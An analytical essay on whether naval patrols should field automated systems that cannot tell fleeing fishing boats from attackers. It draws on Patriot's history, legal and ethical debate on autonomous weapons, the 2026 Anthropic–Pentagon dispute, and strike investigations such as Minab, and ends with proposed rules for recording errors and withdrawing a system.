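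But even if the wording leaves it out, the choice of which boats to box can reveal the software's guess about which ones are threats. If the software boxes only boats with high threat scores, the crew will soon learn that a box means danger. Officers may also neglect the boats without boxes. The developer can reduce the first problem by choosing boats according to a stated rule, such as any turn of more than 90 degrees, and by boxing a few at random.

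A limit on a system's role may also be just a setting. A switch changes Patriot from a semi-automatic mode, in which it cannot fire until an operator authorises it, to an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley argues that the difference can disappear in practice, because an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. If a supplier promises that its software only cues, the reviewer should find out whether the recommending function is absent or turned off.

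### Hail, warning and disabling fire

Officers at sea normally have to signal and warn before they use force. A signal also produces evidence, because it gives innocent crews a reason to stop. With the response rates assumed earlier, if a flagged boat keeps going after the signal, the chance that it is a threat rises from 3.3% to 13%.

Those rates are for a clear signal. If only half of all crews hear and understand it, and the rest carry on as before, about 331 of the 551 harmless boats keep going, along with 18 of the 19 attackers. A boat that keeps going then has only a 5% chance of being a threat.

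Apart from the radio and language problems mentioned earlier, engine noise can drown out a loudspeaker. Some crews will understand the message and still run because they think the people hailing them are pirates. A warning shot is easier to hear, but it carries no instructions, and a crew that flees from it looks as if it has refused an order.

Repeating a call adds little if the reason the crew missed it still applies. Officers learn more by switching to lights or another language, or by seeing someone on deck turn and look at them. Software that tracks the sequence of warnings should record whether the crew showed any sign of noticing, and should not count an unacknowledged signal as a refusal. Otherwise, an automatic sequence could log every step correctly and still go from hailing a deaf fisherman to firing on him in a few minutes.

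Disabling fire reduces the harm of a mistake but does not remove it. Sparrow points out that a shot powerful enough to disable a weapon usually puts people at risk too, and that an attack on a ship's gun may put a hole in the ship. He thinks "sub-lethal" is a better name than "non-lethal" for weapons such as rubber bullets and gas. So the last step before lethal force still needs its own evidence, beyond the crew's failure to respond to earlier steps.

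The sequence takes time, so it is a poor defence against a boat approaching at full speed from a few hundred metres. It is much better suited to a boat that has turned away.

### Sparrow on surrender

Sparrow considers a similar problem, whether a force may use an autonomous weapon that cannot tell when its targets are surrendering. He grants, for the sake of argument, that the weapon can distinguish military objects from civilian ones in some settings. Even there, soldiers become protected when they surrender, so the weapon has to detect the surrender.

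He thinks surrender is hard to recognize because it depends on intentions. The soldiers must intend to stop fighting and to show this so plainly that missing it would be unreasonable. The signs vary between countries and types of unit, and an enemy can fake them. A weapon that accepted every apparent surrender would be easy to defeat, because troops could surrender when it arrived and start fighting again when it left.

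Sparrow considers several ways around the problem. Asking a person for permission before each attack gives up much of the weapon's advantage when communications fail or events move too fast. Attacking only units that are firing would spare those that have surrendered, but the enemy would learn to stop firing whenever the weapon came near. Ships and tanks could carry electronic surrender beacons, though few militias would have them. He sees most promise in confining such weapons to settings where the problem seldom arises. The US Navy's CAPTOR mine, for example, was designed to attack only submerged enemy submarines.

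Outside those settings, his answer depends on how much the weapon does after launch. With what he calls a "tight leash", a person watches a small number of targets, checks that none is surrendering, and launches a weapon that reaches its target soon afterwards. If a ship surrenders while a torpedo is on its way, the result is a tragedy but not a war crime. The torpedo's inability to recognise surrender need not make its use wrong, because a person checked for surrender before launch.

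A weapon on a "long leash" might hunt all military shipping across a wide area for months, without anyone checking whether the particular ship it finds has surrendered. A defender can reply that the person who launches it is allowed to accept a small enough risk of attacking a ship that has surrendered. Sparrow ends undecided, but he raises two objections. The duty to take precautions may be owed to each person under attack, in which case a low average risk does not satisfy it. And sending out a weapon that nobody can surrender to resembles an order to take no prisoners, which the law forbids.

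The argument does not apply to evasion by known enemy fighters. Article 41 protects a fighter who surrenders, but not one who is merely running away. Mistaking a retreating enemy tank for an attacking one does not affect whether a weapon may fire on it.

The argument is stronger for civilians. A soldier has to do something to gain protection, but a fisherman already has it and does not need to signal anything. A surrendering soldier also wants the other side to notice and will use any sign he thinks it will understand. Someone who flees usually hopes not to be noticed, and no agreed sign means "I am only running away", so a beacon would not help much. The patrol's system also cannot tell military from civilian, an ability Sparrow assumes his weapons have.

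Tightly limiting a weapon's task solves less than it seems to. It works for the torpedo because the person who fires it already knows that the target is an enemy warship. An officer who has only a flagged track does not know what the boat is, and a faster missile gives him no more evidence. If he has good evidence from another source that the boat is attacking, he can launch, and the system's inability to tell evasion from threat no longer matters. When the task is only loosely limited, nobody looks for such evidence, so Sparrow's first objection seems decisive wherever civilians may be present.

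### Whether limits hold

Defenders of limited systems can point to a long record of use. Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot have for decades been able to select and engage targets without a human decision, under defined conditions, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that at least 89 militaries use air defence systems. If limits routinely failed, there should be many more known disasters.

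This is good evidence for missile defence, with some reservations. Eleven years without a reported incident is encouraging, but calculating an error rate would require the number of engagements. Most of the record also comes from firing at fast objects in the sky, so it is weak evidence for how well the system would handle small boats near a fishing port.

Critics reply that such limits weaken over time. When the US Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Early studies, some of them Hawley's, had found the software unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. Later upgrades let Patriot engage ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for an operator to handle each step. Crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi missiles in 1991, and the army came to rely on it and also reduced its crews' training and experience. Hawley warned against this course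 in a 1992 paper. After the losses in Iraq, a member of the army's investigating team told him that he had predicted everything that happened to Patriot there in that paper.

There was a good reason for the first step in that history, which is why such pressure is hard to resist. A patrol that has used a system to cue cameras for two years without trouble will find it natural to let the system recommend boardings, especially if crews are short of people. But those two years provide no evidence about how well the system recommends boardings. Anyone who proposes to relax a limit should have to test the system again for the wider task.

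After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without specific permission for each shot, even in self-defence. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017, so a strict limit can last. But a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get permission. No more missiles came during that campaign, which Hawley attributes to luck.

Militaries still mistook aircraft for missiles after 2003. In December 2024, a US Navy ship shot down one of the Navy's own jets over the Red Sea after misidentifying it as a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both aviators survived. Abraham (2026) reports in *Iran war* that Navy investigators blamed insufficient joint training and shortcomings in internal checks, among other factors.

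Another recent case is weaker evidence. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss of three American jets in March 2026 to Kuwaiti air defences. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that a Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. If so, the losses are not evidence about automatic ground batteries.

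### A boat with nobody aboard

In June 2026 an unarmed drone boat about 12 feet long came within several hundred metres of a Chinese guided-missile destroyer off the Philippine island of Luzon. The drone, called Lightfish, belonged to the California company Seasats. TWZ's *Chinese Destroyer's Encounter With U.S. Drone Boat Highlights Future Rules Of Engagement* reports that the destroyer took evasive action and did not fire. Seasats' chief executive, Mike Flanigan, said he did not know what the Chinese crew intended.

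A hail would have produced little evidence, because nobody was aboard to answer it. Seasats' staff ashore learned of this encounter immediately. But when another Chinese destroyer shadowed a Lightfish near Guam for 20 minutes in 2025, the company found out only afterwards, according to Breaking Defense's *USV maker Seasats says drone came within meters of Chinese warship* (2025). If harmless drones and drones carrying explosives are equally silent, a crew cannot use silence to tell them apart.

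Operators could restore some of that evidence by programming their drones to respond. Flanigan thinks drone boats should always keep clear of crewed vessels and follow the collision rules where possible. If harmless drones reliably did so, a drone that kept closing on a warship would stand out. An attacker could still imitate harmless drones until the last few hundred metres.

Mistakes also do less harm when the target is uncrewed. Sinking a Lightfish by mistake would kill nobody and would destroy a boat worth about $240,000 (Baird Maritime, *Small sea drone gets close to Chinese warship in Philippine waters*). Holding fire could endanger a destroyer's crew, since drone boats have badly damaged warships in the Black Sea. The threshold for firing is therefore much lower than for a crewed boat, and TWZ suggests that shooting at drones that come too close could become commonplace.

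That reasoning holds only if the crew is right that the boat is empty. A rule that allows fire only at uncrewed targets replaces the question of intent with the question of whether anyone is aboard. Sparrow notes that this may also be hard to tell, since a robotic tank can look very much like a crewed one. At sea, a low boat in the dark may have people lying in it.

A mistake also risks more than the price of the hull. Lowy Institute's *The trigger for Asia's next war* (2026) argues that a hull heading for a warship looks the same whatever it carries, and that a captain could mistake a private company's drone for a government's. In response to the June encounter, China's foreign ministry warned that close approaches to its ships could lead to accidental incidents.

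If the patrol vessel has no crew, its commander can be more patient. He can order it never to fire first, which would be a hard order to give a ship full of sailors. Waiting for the other boat to fire removes the need to guess its intentions from a turn. The order works less well if the patrol vessel is guarding a crewed ship, or if the approaching boat is packed with explosives and will never fire.

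## The case for and against fielding

Limits on task, area and role reduce the harm from a system's mistakes, but a navy still has to decide whether to field the system. Supporters and opponents have mostly argued about autonomous weapons in general. Some of their arguments are weaker, and others stronger, when applied to a system that cannot tell evasion from threat.

### People make the same mistake

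Supporters' main argument is that a system should be compared with people, not with perfection. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller made this argument in a 2023 article on how critics of autonomous weapons imagine "the human". He wrote that cognitive biases, negative emotions and the pressure of the situation distort soldiers' judgment. He expected machines to identify targets more accurately and comply better with the law because they lack these weaknesses. The strikes in Uruzgan and Kabul fit his description of human judgment, since crews with hours of video mistook ordinary driving for preparation for an attack.

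Larry Lewis, who has analysed civilian casualties for the US military, says that misidentification caused roughly half of the incidents in which US forces harmed civilians in Afghanistan. If so, a system that prevented half of these mistakes and added none would cut the number of incidents by about a quarter. But we can't tell from this figure how often soldiers misidentify people, because it leaves out the occasions when they watched a suspicious group, worked out that they were farmers and held fire.

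In *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, a published reply to Heller, Bo (2025) asks how anyone can compare machines with people when statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. She adds that states have not agreed how accurate an autonomous weapon must be, and that accuracy measured on one sample may not hold in new circumstances. She also cites medical research in which people tolerated fewer errors from AI than from other people.

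She is right that the statistics are missing, but this weakens the case on both sides, because opponents cannot show that machines are worse without them. A navy can also produce the figures for its own crews by running the seeded-error trial described earlier.

Bo's other, more serious objection is that armed forces mostly plan to combine people and machines, so comparing one against the other is unrealistic. People choose and label the training data, and the software then influences what officers look at and decide. Suppose an analyst labels a fleeing boat as a threat, a program learns from the label, and an officer approves the resulting alert. Nobody could sensibly attribute that mistake to the people alone or the machine alone. The useful comparison is therefore between crews with the system and the same crews without it.

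This objection also weakens Heller's claim about bias. A system trained on labels from frightened soldiers will repeat their mistakes, although it feels no fear.

### Waiting without fear

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a machine need not protect itself. A soldier who waits to see whether a stranger is armed may die, so he has a reason to shoot early. A robot can move closer, wait, and even let the stranger shoot first, because its owner risks only equipment. Arkin did not claim that existing robots were good enough, and in 2013 he favoured a moratorium until they were.

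Arkin's argument that a machine without fear can wait before firing suits evasion well, because a boat that is only fleeing will usually show it by getting farther away. But a machine holds fire only if it is designed to. Phalanx feels no fear, and it fires within seconds because its designers built it to protect a ship full of people. A navy that relies on Arkin's argument should write the wait into the specification, test it, and record who may change it, because a commander who has lost several expensive boats will be tempted to shorten it.

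Fear for one's own life is only one cause of mistakes. The drone crew that misread the convoy in Uruzgan were in Nevada and in no danger, but they were worried about the soldiers on the ground. A machine guarding those soldiers would face the same choice between waiting and protecting them.

The operator of a remotely piloted boat can be just as patient, as long as the radio link works. Arkin's argument is therefore a good reason to send uncrewed vessels towards suspicious boats, but a much weaker reason to let software decide when to open fire.

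### Too little time, and worse weapons

The least disputed argument for automatic weapons is that some attacks arrive too fast for a person to respond. Even firm opponents leave room for it. Suchman (2016), in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, calls for a ban on autonomous weapons but sets aside defences that respond to unambiguous signals from an uncrewed device posing an imminent threat. As the earlier comparison of missiles and speedboats showed, the argument does not apply to a boat that turns away.

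Supporters also warn that refusing an imperfect system may leave a worse one in use. A navy that rejects a camera-guided weapon because it sometimes mistakes fishing boats for attackers may lay mines instead, which do not distinguish between the two. The argument is sound if the new system replaces the worse one, so a reviewer should ask which weapons the navy will withdraw. If it will withdraw none, the new system's mistakes will add to the existing ones.

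A more accurate system can also lead to more attacks. Suppose a crew makes 100 attacks in a year, and 4% of them hit harmless boats. A new system halves the error rate but finds targets so quickly that the crew makes 300 attacks. Wrongful attacks rise from four to six. Supporters can answer that some of the extra attacks stop real attackers, so a fair comparison has to count those too.

The Ploughshares Monitor's *AI targeting in Gaza and beyond* (2024), from a Canadian disarmament group, doubts that AI has made war more precise. It reports that Israel's military used several AI systems in its 2021 operation in Gaza, including one called Gospel that was supposed to help keep civilian casualties low. About 243 Palestinians died. Israel said that more than 100 were Hamas operatives and blamed Hamas's own rockets for the other deaths. The article questions how so many civilians could be dying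 in the war that began in 2023 if the systems were so advanced, and suggests that the technology may not live up to the claims made for it.

A death toll alone cannot show how accurate a system is, because the toll also depends on how many targets commanders attack, which bombs they use and how many civilian deaths they are willing to accept. For the same reason, a supplier cannot promise that a more accurate system will save civilians.

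### Asking why someone is running

A soldier who sees a man running can shout to him, ask a neighbour, or remember that a shot has just frightened the whole street, but a classifier can use only the data its designers arranged for it to receive.

Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied AI for decades, makes a more general version of this argument. Military rules do not spell out every condition for applying them. A soldier ordered to attack only fighters must judge whether a particular person in a particular place is one, which requires what she calls situational awareness. A machine's designers must specify the conditions in advance, and she argues that nobody can do this for civilians. The law offers no list of features to recognise, because Additional Protocol I defines a civilian essentially as someone who is not a combatant. In her view, training on examples does not solve the problem,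 because the program still depends on data in a format that someone has specified.

Language models can now discuss an unfamiliar scene without anyone having written rules for it, so Suchman's 2016 claim that AI had made no progress on situational awareness is out of date. Software could also hail a boat in several languages and interpret the answer, so the objection that "a classifier cannot ask" holds for a program that receives only tracks, but not for every machine.

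The harder part of her argument still holds. Somebody has to know which question is worth asking and whether the answer makes sense on this coast today. A model may invent a fluent explanation of why a crew fled, and only trials with real evaders and attackers would show how often that happens. Bo adds that many states still consider it difficult to train systems to recognise people who are wounded, surrendering or no longer taking part in hostilities.

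People often fail to ask, too. In the eight hours before the Kabul strike, nobody established whose office the driver was visiting, and a pilot watching video from another continent cannot shout to anyone. Suchman herself treats autonomy as something that particular combinations of people and technology make possible. A reviewer can therefore compare what the crew can find out with and without the system. A system whose early alerts give officers time to hail a boat helps them understand the situation, but one that speeds up decisions until nobody has time to hail leaves them understanding less than they would without it.

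### The same fault in every copy

Unlike people, identical programs all make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 patrols each meet one fleeing fishing boat every night. If each human crew independently has a 5% chance of mistaking the boat for an attacker, the crews make about five mistakes a night, and the chance of 20 or more in one night is below one in a million.

Now suppose that all 100 patrols rely on the same software, which works perfectly except in certain weather that occurs on 5% of nights. The average is still five mistakes a night, so an average error rate would not distinguish this fleet from the first. But all the mistakes now come on about one night in 20, when the software marks all 100 fishing boats as attackers.

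Supporters of fielding have two good answers. A developer can correct a fault in every copy of a system at once, whereas a navy has to retrain its crews. Crews are also less independent than the example assumes, because they share training, rules and warnings. After the attack on the *Stark*, every American captain in the Gulf had the same reason to fire sooner.

The first answer depends on someone noticing the fault before it does much harm. A navy can make this more likely by starting with five patrols instead of 100, although a summer trial will not reveal a fault that occurs only in winter weather.

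An opponent may also look for the fault. Suchman notes that opponents in combat work "hard and ingeniously" to defeat assumptions about how they will behave, which people rarely do in settings where automation has succeeded. People can be tricked too, but a crew that has been fooled may warn the others, while unchanged software may fail in the same way on every boat. An enemy might even want the system to attack fishermen, because the deaths would discredit the navy. The adaptive trials described earlier reduce this risk, but only for a time.

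### Who answers for a mistake

If a system attacks a fishing boat by mistake, the developer did not choose that boat, the commander did not know about it, and the officer may have had only seconds to object. Critics call this an accountability gap, meaning that no one can be held criminally responsible for the wrongful attack.

Heller replies that the gap already exists. A soldier who attacks a family's car because he honestly mistakes it for an enemy tank does not commit a war crime. Heller thinks the gap that machines create matters only if it is larger than the present one, and he expects machines to make fewer such mistakes.

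Bo accepts that there is a gap today but not that it is inevitable. She suspects that people use the word "mistake" to hide faults in how a force selects its targets. Each participant can blame somebody else's estimate or intelligence, and AI adds more participants. She warns that blame may fall on the wrong person. Studies of aviation accidents found that automated systems took over more of the flying while responsibility stayed with the pilot. When she wrote in 2025, nobody had prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system.

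Heller's comparison works for a single honest mistake, but not for a system whose error rate is known from testing. Suppose testers report that a weapon marks 40% of evaders as threats, and a commander still lets it fire by itself off a fishing coast. He knows it will attack some crews, though not which ones. Investigators would have the test report, which is better evidence than they usually get of what a frightened soldier believed.

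It is less certain whether a court could convict him. According to Bo, war crimes of this kind require direct intent, though she expects the law to shift towards a standard of foreseeable risk. Under that standard, a navy that never tested its system on evaders could say that it foresaw nothing, so the law would also have to treat a failure to test as a fault.

### Machine killing as such

Some opponents would object even to a system that made fewer mistakes than people. Human Rights Watch has long argued that a machine cannot respect the dignity of the person it kills, and the ICRC's proposal to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people also rests partly on ethical grounds. Neither organization relies on ethical objections alone. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published just before the November conference in Geneva, also argued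 from consequences, warning that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

The dignity objection concerns what the attacker owes the person attacked: someone should have considered whether there was reason to kill him. A natural reply is that a fisherman gains no dignity by being shot by a panicking sailor, and that bombs and shells have always killed people whom nobody looked at, but this does not address what the attacker owes. A program that matches the turn of the fisherman's boat to a profile has not considered whether there was reason to kill him, and neither has an officer who approves the match in seconds. Anyone who holds this view should therefore also reject nominal human control, but need not reject a system that only points a camera.

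Suppose that crews wrongly kill ten people a year and a machine would wrongly kill five. Refusing to field the machine would then mean five more wrongful deaths a year. Opponents can dispute the numbers, but those who object on principle have to accept those extra deaths if the numbers are right. Supporters, in turn, have to accept that a force would wrongly kill five people a year without anyone having considered their cases.

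### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, publicly disputed whether current AI is reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Anthropic makes the Claude language models, which US defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, traces the dispute to the autumn of 2025, when the Pentagon told the company to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

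In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) Amodei did not oppose such weapons in principle and said they might prove critical to national defence, but he thought they needed oversight and safeguards that did not yet exist. By his account, Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, and the Pentagon did not accept.

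Defense Secretary Hegseth held that the military must have "full, unrestricted access" to the models for every lawful purpose, and that no company may veto its operations. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said that the Pentagon's new contract wording had made "virtually no progress" on the company's two limits.

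On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage. The Pentagon argued in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable its model or change its behaviour during an operation. The limits on the model's use existed only in the contract, and Judge Lin found it undisputed that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it.

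The Pentagon had a stronger argument about who decides. An official said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders, at a December 2025 meeting, had expected the military to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. A commander under attack cannot reasonably wait for a supplier's permission. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company cannot embed itself in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". But the Pentagon could avoid any veto by buying from another supplier. Lin wrote that it was free to do so, and Amodei had offered to help with the transition.

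The courts have so far reached different results under two laws. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the designation before her was illegal. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A bipartisan group of former officials supported the request, as Vincent (2026) reported for the news site DefenseScoop. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree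 to rehear the case.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been replacing Anthropic's models. Vincent reported in September that the Pentagon was about to finish replacing them for classified work (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

The judges were deciding whether the government could exclude a supplier, so neither ruling settles whether such models are reliable enough to fire weapons. Amodei's statement is some evidence that they were not reliable enough in February 2026, because Anthropic knows its models well and stood to lose business by saying so. But he published no error rates, and Anthropic had other motives. It told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Hegseth's remark about other suppliers is weaker evidence, since a supplier may raise no concerns because it has not looked for problems.

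Both sides described the technology as unpredictable. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, one judge who later joined the majority said the model might not work as the government wanted, and another called it "a fundamental black box". The judges meant this as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic, but it is also a reason to be careful about letting any such model fire a weapon, whoever makes it. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models.

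The appeals court's majority also worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. A system that holds fire when it cannot tell evasion from threat might look to its commander like one that has broken down. The contract should therefore state when the system should hold fire, and the screen should show the crew that it is doing so by design.

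### What evidence could settle

Several of these disagreements are partly about facts that a navy could find out. Others would remain if everyone accepted the same figures.

| Disagreement | Evidence that would help | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Whether crews make fewer mistakes with the system | Trials on comparable boats, with and without it | How many wrongful attacks to accept for each real attack stopped |
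| Whether uncrewed vessels wait longer before firing | Records of how long they held fire and who changed the setting | How much risk a force should accept to spare strangers |
| Whether fielding reduces civilian deaths | Counts of attacks and deaths before and after, and a list of weapons withdrawn | Whether lives saved can justify wrongful deaths that planners expect |
| Whether current models are reliable enough for autonomous weapons | Error rates on evaders and attackers in the planned setting | Whether a supplier may insist on limits stricter than the law |
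| Who is responsible for a wrongful attack | Records of what developers and commanders knew | Whether knowingly taking the risk should be a crime |
| Whether a machine may ever decide to kill | None | The whole question |

Even where more evidence would help, a navy may have to decide before it has enough. The decision then depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose that crews without the system wrongly approve attacks on 10 of 100 evaders, and crews with it on 7 of another 100. With so few cases, the system's true effect could range from about 5 percentage points worse to 11 points better (the 95% confidence interval). The navy would therefore keep the system ashore if supporters had to prove an improvement, but field it if opponents had to prove harm. With the same error rates in two groups of 700, the interval would no longer include zero, and the burden of proof would matter much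 less.

Suchman places the burden of proof on those who propose such weapons. A supporter can object that no navy has ever had to prove that its crews are safe without one, so this rule protects existing practice however bad it is. The objection is fair for a system that only points a camera, since a navy can field it while collecting more results and lose little if it turns out to be useless. But the mistakes of a weapon that fires by itself would kill people in the boats, and the law already requires an attacker in doubt to treat them as civilians, so whoever wants to let it fire should have to prove that it is fit to do so.

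## Recording errors and withdrawing a system

A system that was fit for use when a navy fielded it may become unfit as traffic, opponents and software change. The navy will notice only if it checks what happened after each alert. The civilian-casualty analyst Larry Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", whoever or whatever made the decision. Without that check, he said, a force cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

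### What to record

For each encounter, the navy needs to keep

- what the sensors recorded, including any signal to stop, and which version of the software was running,
- what the system showed the officer, including its score and any abstention,
- what the officer did, when, and after looking at which evidence, and
- what the boat turned out to be.

Without the sensor data, nobody can rerun the encounter on a later version of the software. If the navy keeps only the officer's decision, it has no record of the alerts the officer rejected, including the system's false alarms.

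The last item is the hardest to get. Officers who board a boat can see nets, drugs or weapons, though a rifle on deck may be there for protection against pirates. If the boat gets away, no one can inspect it, and a missile may destroy the evidence. The record should therefore say "armed", "fired", "nothing found" or "unknown", and leave out verdicts such as "threat confirmed".

Often nobody visits the site after an air strike. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths in air strikes, studied declassified Pentagon documents and found cases in which militants' supposed weapons had never existed. Reviewers discovered this from better images, which they examined only because someone had alleged civilian harm. Even an allegation may take a long time to have any effect. In May 2023 a US drone strike in Syria killed a civilian instead of the al-Qaeda leader it was meant for. The Pentagon acknowledged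 this a year later (Boccia 2024, *US military acknowledges errant drone strike last year killed a civilian*). 3 News Now reported that lawmakers complained Central Command had waited at least two weeks to open even a preliminary inquiry, despite credible reports. Until the military recognised the mistake, test data built from its own records could have counted the strike as a success.

Suppose a force attacks 200 boats that a system has flagged. It learns who was aboard 50 of them, and 10 of those 50 were harmless. If it counts the other 150 as threats, it will report that 95% of the attacks were correct. Among the boats it knows about, the figure is 80%. In general, with *n* attacks, *k* confirmed errors and *u* unknown outcomes, the true error rate lies between

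*k*/*n* and (*k* + *u*)/*n*,

which here means between 5% and 80%. The 20% error rate among the known cases is a poor guide to the rest, because a force is more likely to hear about a strike near a town, where relatives complain, than about one far out at sea. Choosing some of the unknown cases at random and investigating them thoroughly would give a better estimate.

Britain's Ministry of Defence has said there is "no evidence or indication" that its strikes in Iraq and Syria caused civilian casualties, according to Common Dreams. Critics say Britain does not monitor such harm properly. If they are right, the ministry's statement could be true even if the strikes had killed many civilians.

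### "No way of knowing"

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, was standing a few metres from a parked car in Iraq when a strike hit it and killed him. That month, Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said Maven's computer vision had helped to identify the targets. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), from a joint investigation with The Independent, concluded that this appeared to be the first time any military had acknowledged a civilian death in an AI-assisted strike.

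The investigators asked whether AI had caused the error. A Central Command spokesperson first said an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 Moore had described.

The second statement concerns only one strike. Some accounts read it more broadly, but it is not an admission that the military can never tell when it has used AI. It still weakens the first statement, because "no indication" may mean only that nobody wrote anything down. Airwars, which has reviewed hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm, says they aim to establish whether civilians were harmed and do not examine the technology used to choose the target.

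Even proof that Maven picked out the car would not show that Maven made a mistake. The car may have been a lawful target and al-Rawi a bystander, in which case the error was failing to see him or accepting the risk to him. Nobody outside the military can tell which of these happened without the strike's records.

Recording the use of AI need not be difficult. In 2025 Vice Admiral Whitworth, then head of the agency that runs Project Maven, said the agency had created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. A targeting team could copy that disclosure into the file for each strike.

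### The school in Minab

The strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, is relevant here because the public still does not know what part software played, even though investigators had far more evidence than they would after an attack on a boat. The strike did not involve misread movement, since a building cannot flee or approach.

At least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school on the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, while staff were sending the children home. Airwars (2026) has recorded at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The local prosecutor's final count was 156, after earlier Iranian reports of 168.

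The school building had once stood inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2016 a fence separated it from the compound, and satellite images showed a sports field and walls painted blue and pink, The New York Times (2026) reported. But the Defense Intelligence Agency data that Central Command received still labelled the school a military target. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), 25 senators cited reports that an analyst had noticed as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school. The analyst had recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the targeting database. Others reviewed the site several times after that, but nobody corrected the database.

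The targeting software may have given a useful warning. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that databases flagged intelligence about possible targets as badly out of date. Two of his sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

On 12 March, Jacobs, Ansari and Crow (2026) and more than 100 other House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had checked it. Central Command had already declined to discuss the strike or any role for AI, citing the pending investigation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The preliminary findings attributed the strike to a "human error", and former officials told the news site Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame. However, Crust News' *Hegseth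 Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) summarises a later Bloomberg report that the investigators found flawed intelligence, out-of-date images and an overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had still not released the findings when O'Connor wrote on 26 November.

If these reports are right, the strike had several causes, and some of them cannot be assigned to people or machines alone. People failed to update the database, but the analyst's warning went astray because of how someone had designed the tools. Commanders ignored the alerts while trying to approve targets at a pace that software had made possible. Correcting any one of these faults might have saved the children, so it makes little sense to assign the machine a percentage of the error. Blaming "overreliance on AI" does not separate the two either, because the phrase describes what people did with a machine.

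Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), by the legal scholar Natali Gbele, argues that the label "human error" can hide how software influences what intelligence analysts see and how they interpret it. She concludes that the duty to verify a target includes checking the software's reliability. That reading of the duty is sound, but her account of Minab applies only if Maven played a part. The warnings that Cohen later reported also support the opposite lesson, that commanders should sometimes have relied on the software more.

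It is more useful to ask which changes would have prevented the strike, and the records can help answer that. They could show whether Maven displayed the old label, whether it ranked the school above other sites, and whether the warning reached the person who approved the strike. The same approach works for a false alert about a boat. There, the records would show whether nets were visible on camera and whether the officer opened the image.

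### Rules for withdrawal

A reviewer should set the conditions for withdrawing a system before anyone fields it, because crews who have come to depend on it will find reasons to excuse its mistakes. The rules for the patrol might look like this.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The system wrongly flags at least 8 in a batch of 200 known evaders | Stop using its alerts and look for the cause |
| An attack based on an alert kills or injures someone on a harmless boat | Suspend the system on every vessel and investigate |
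| The outcomes of more than a quarter of flagged encounters are still unknown after 90 days | Suspend it until investigators have resolved enough of them |
| Attackers start using fishing boats as cover, or the share of boats that turn away doubles | Repeat the trials under the new conditions |
| The supplier changes the software, the model or a sensor | Keep the old version until the new one passes |

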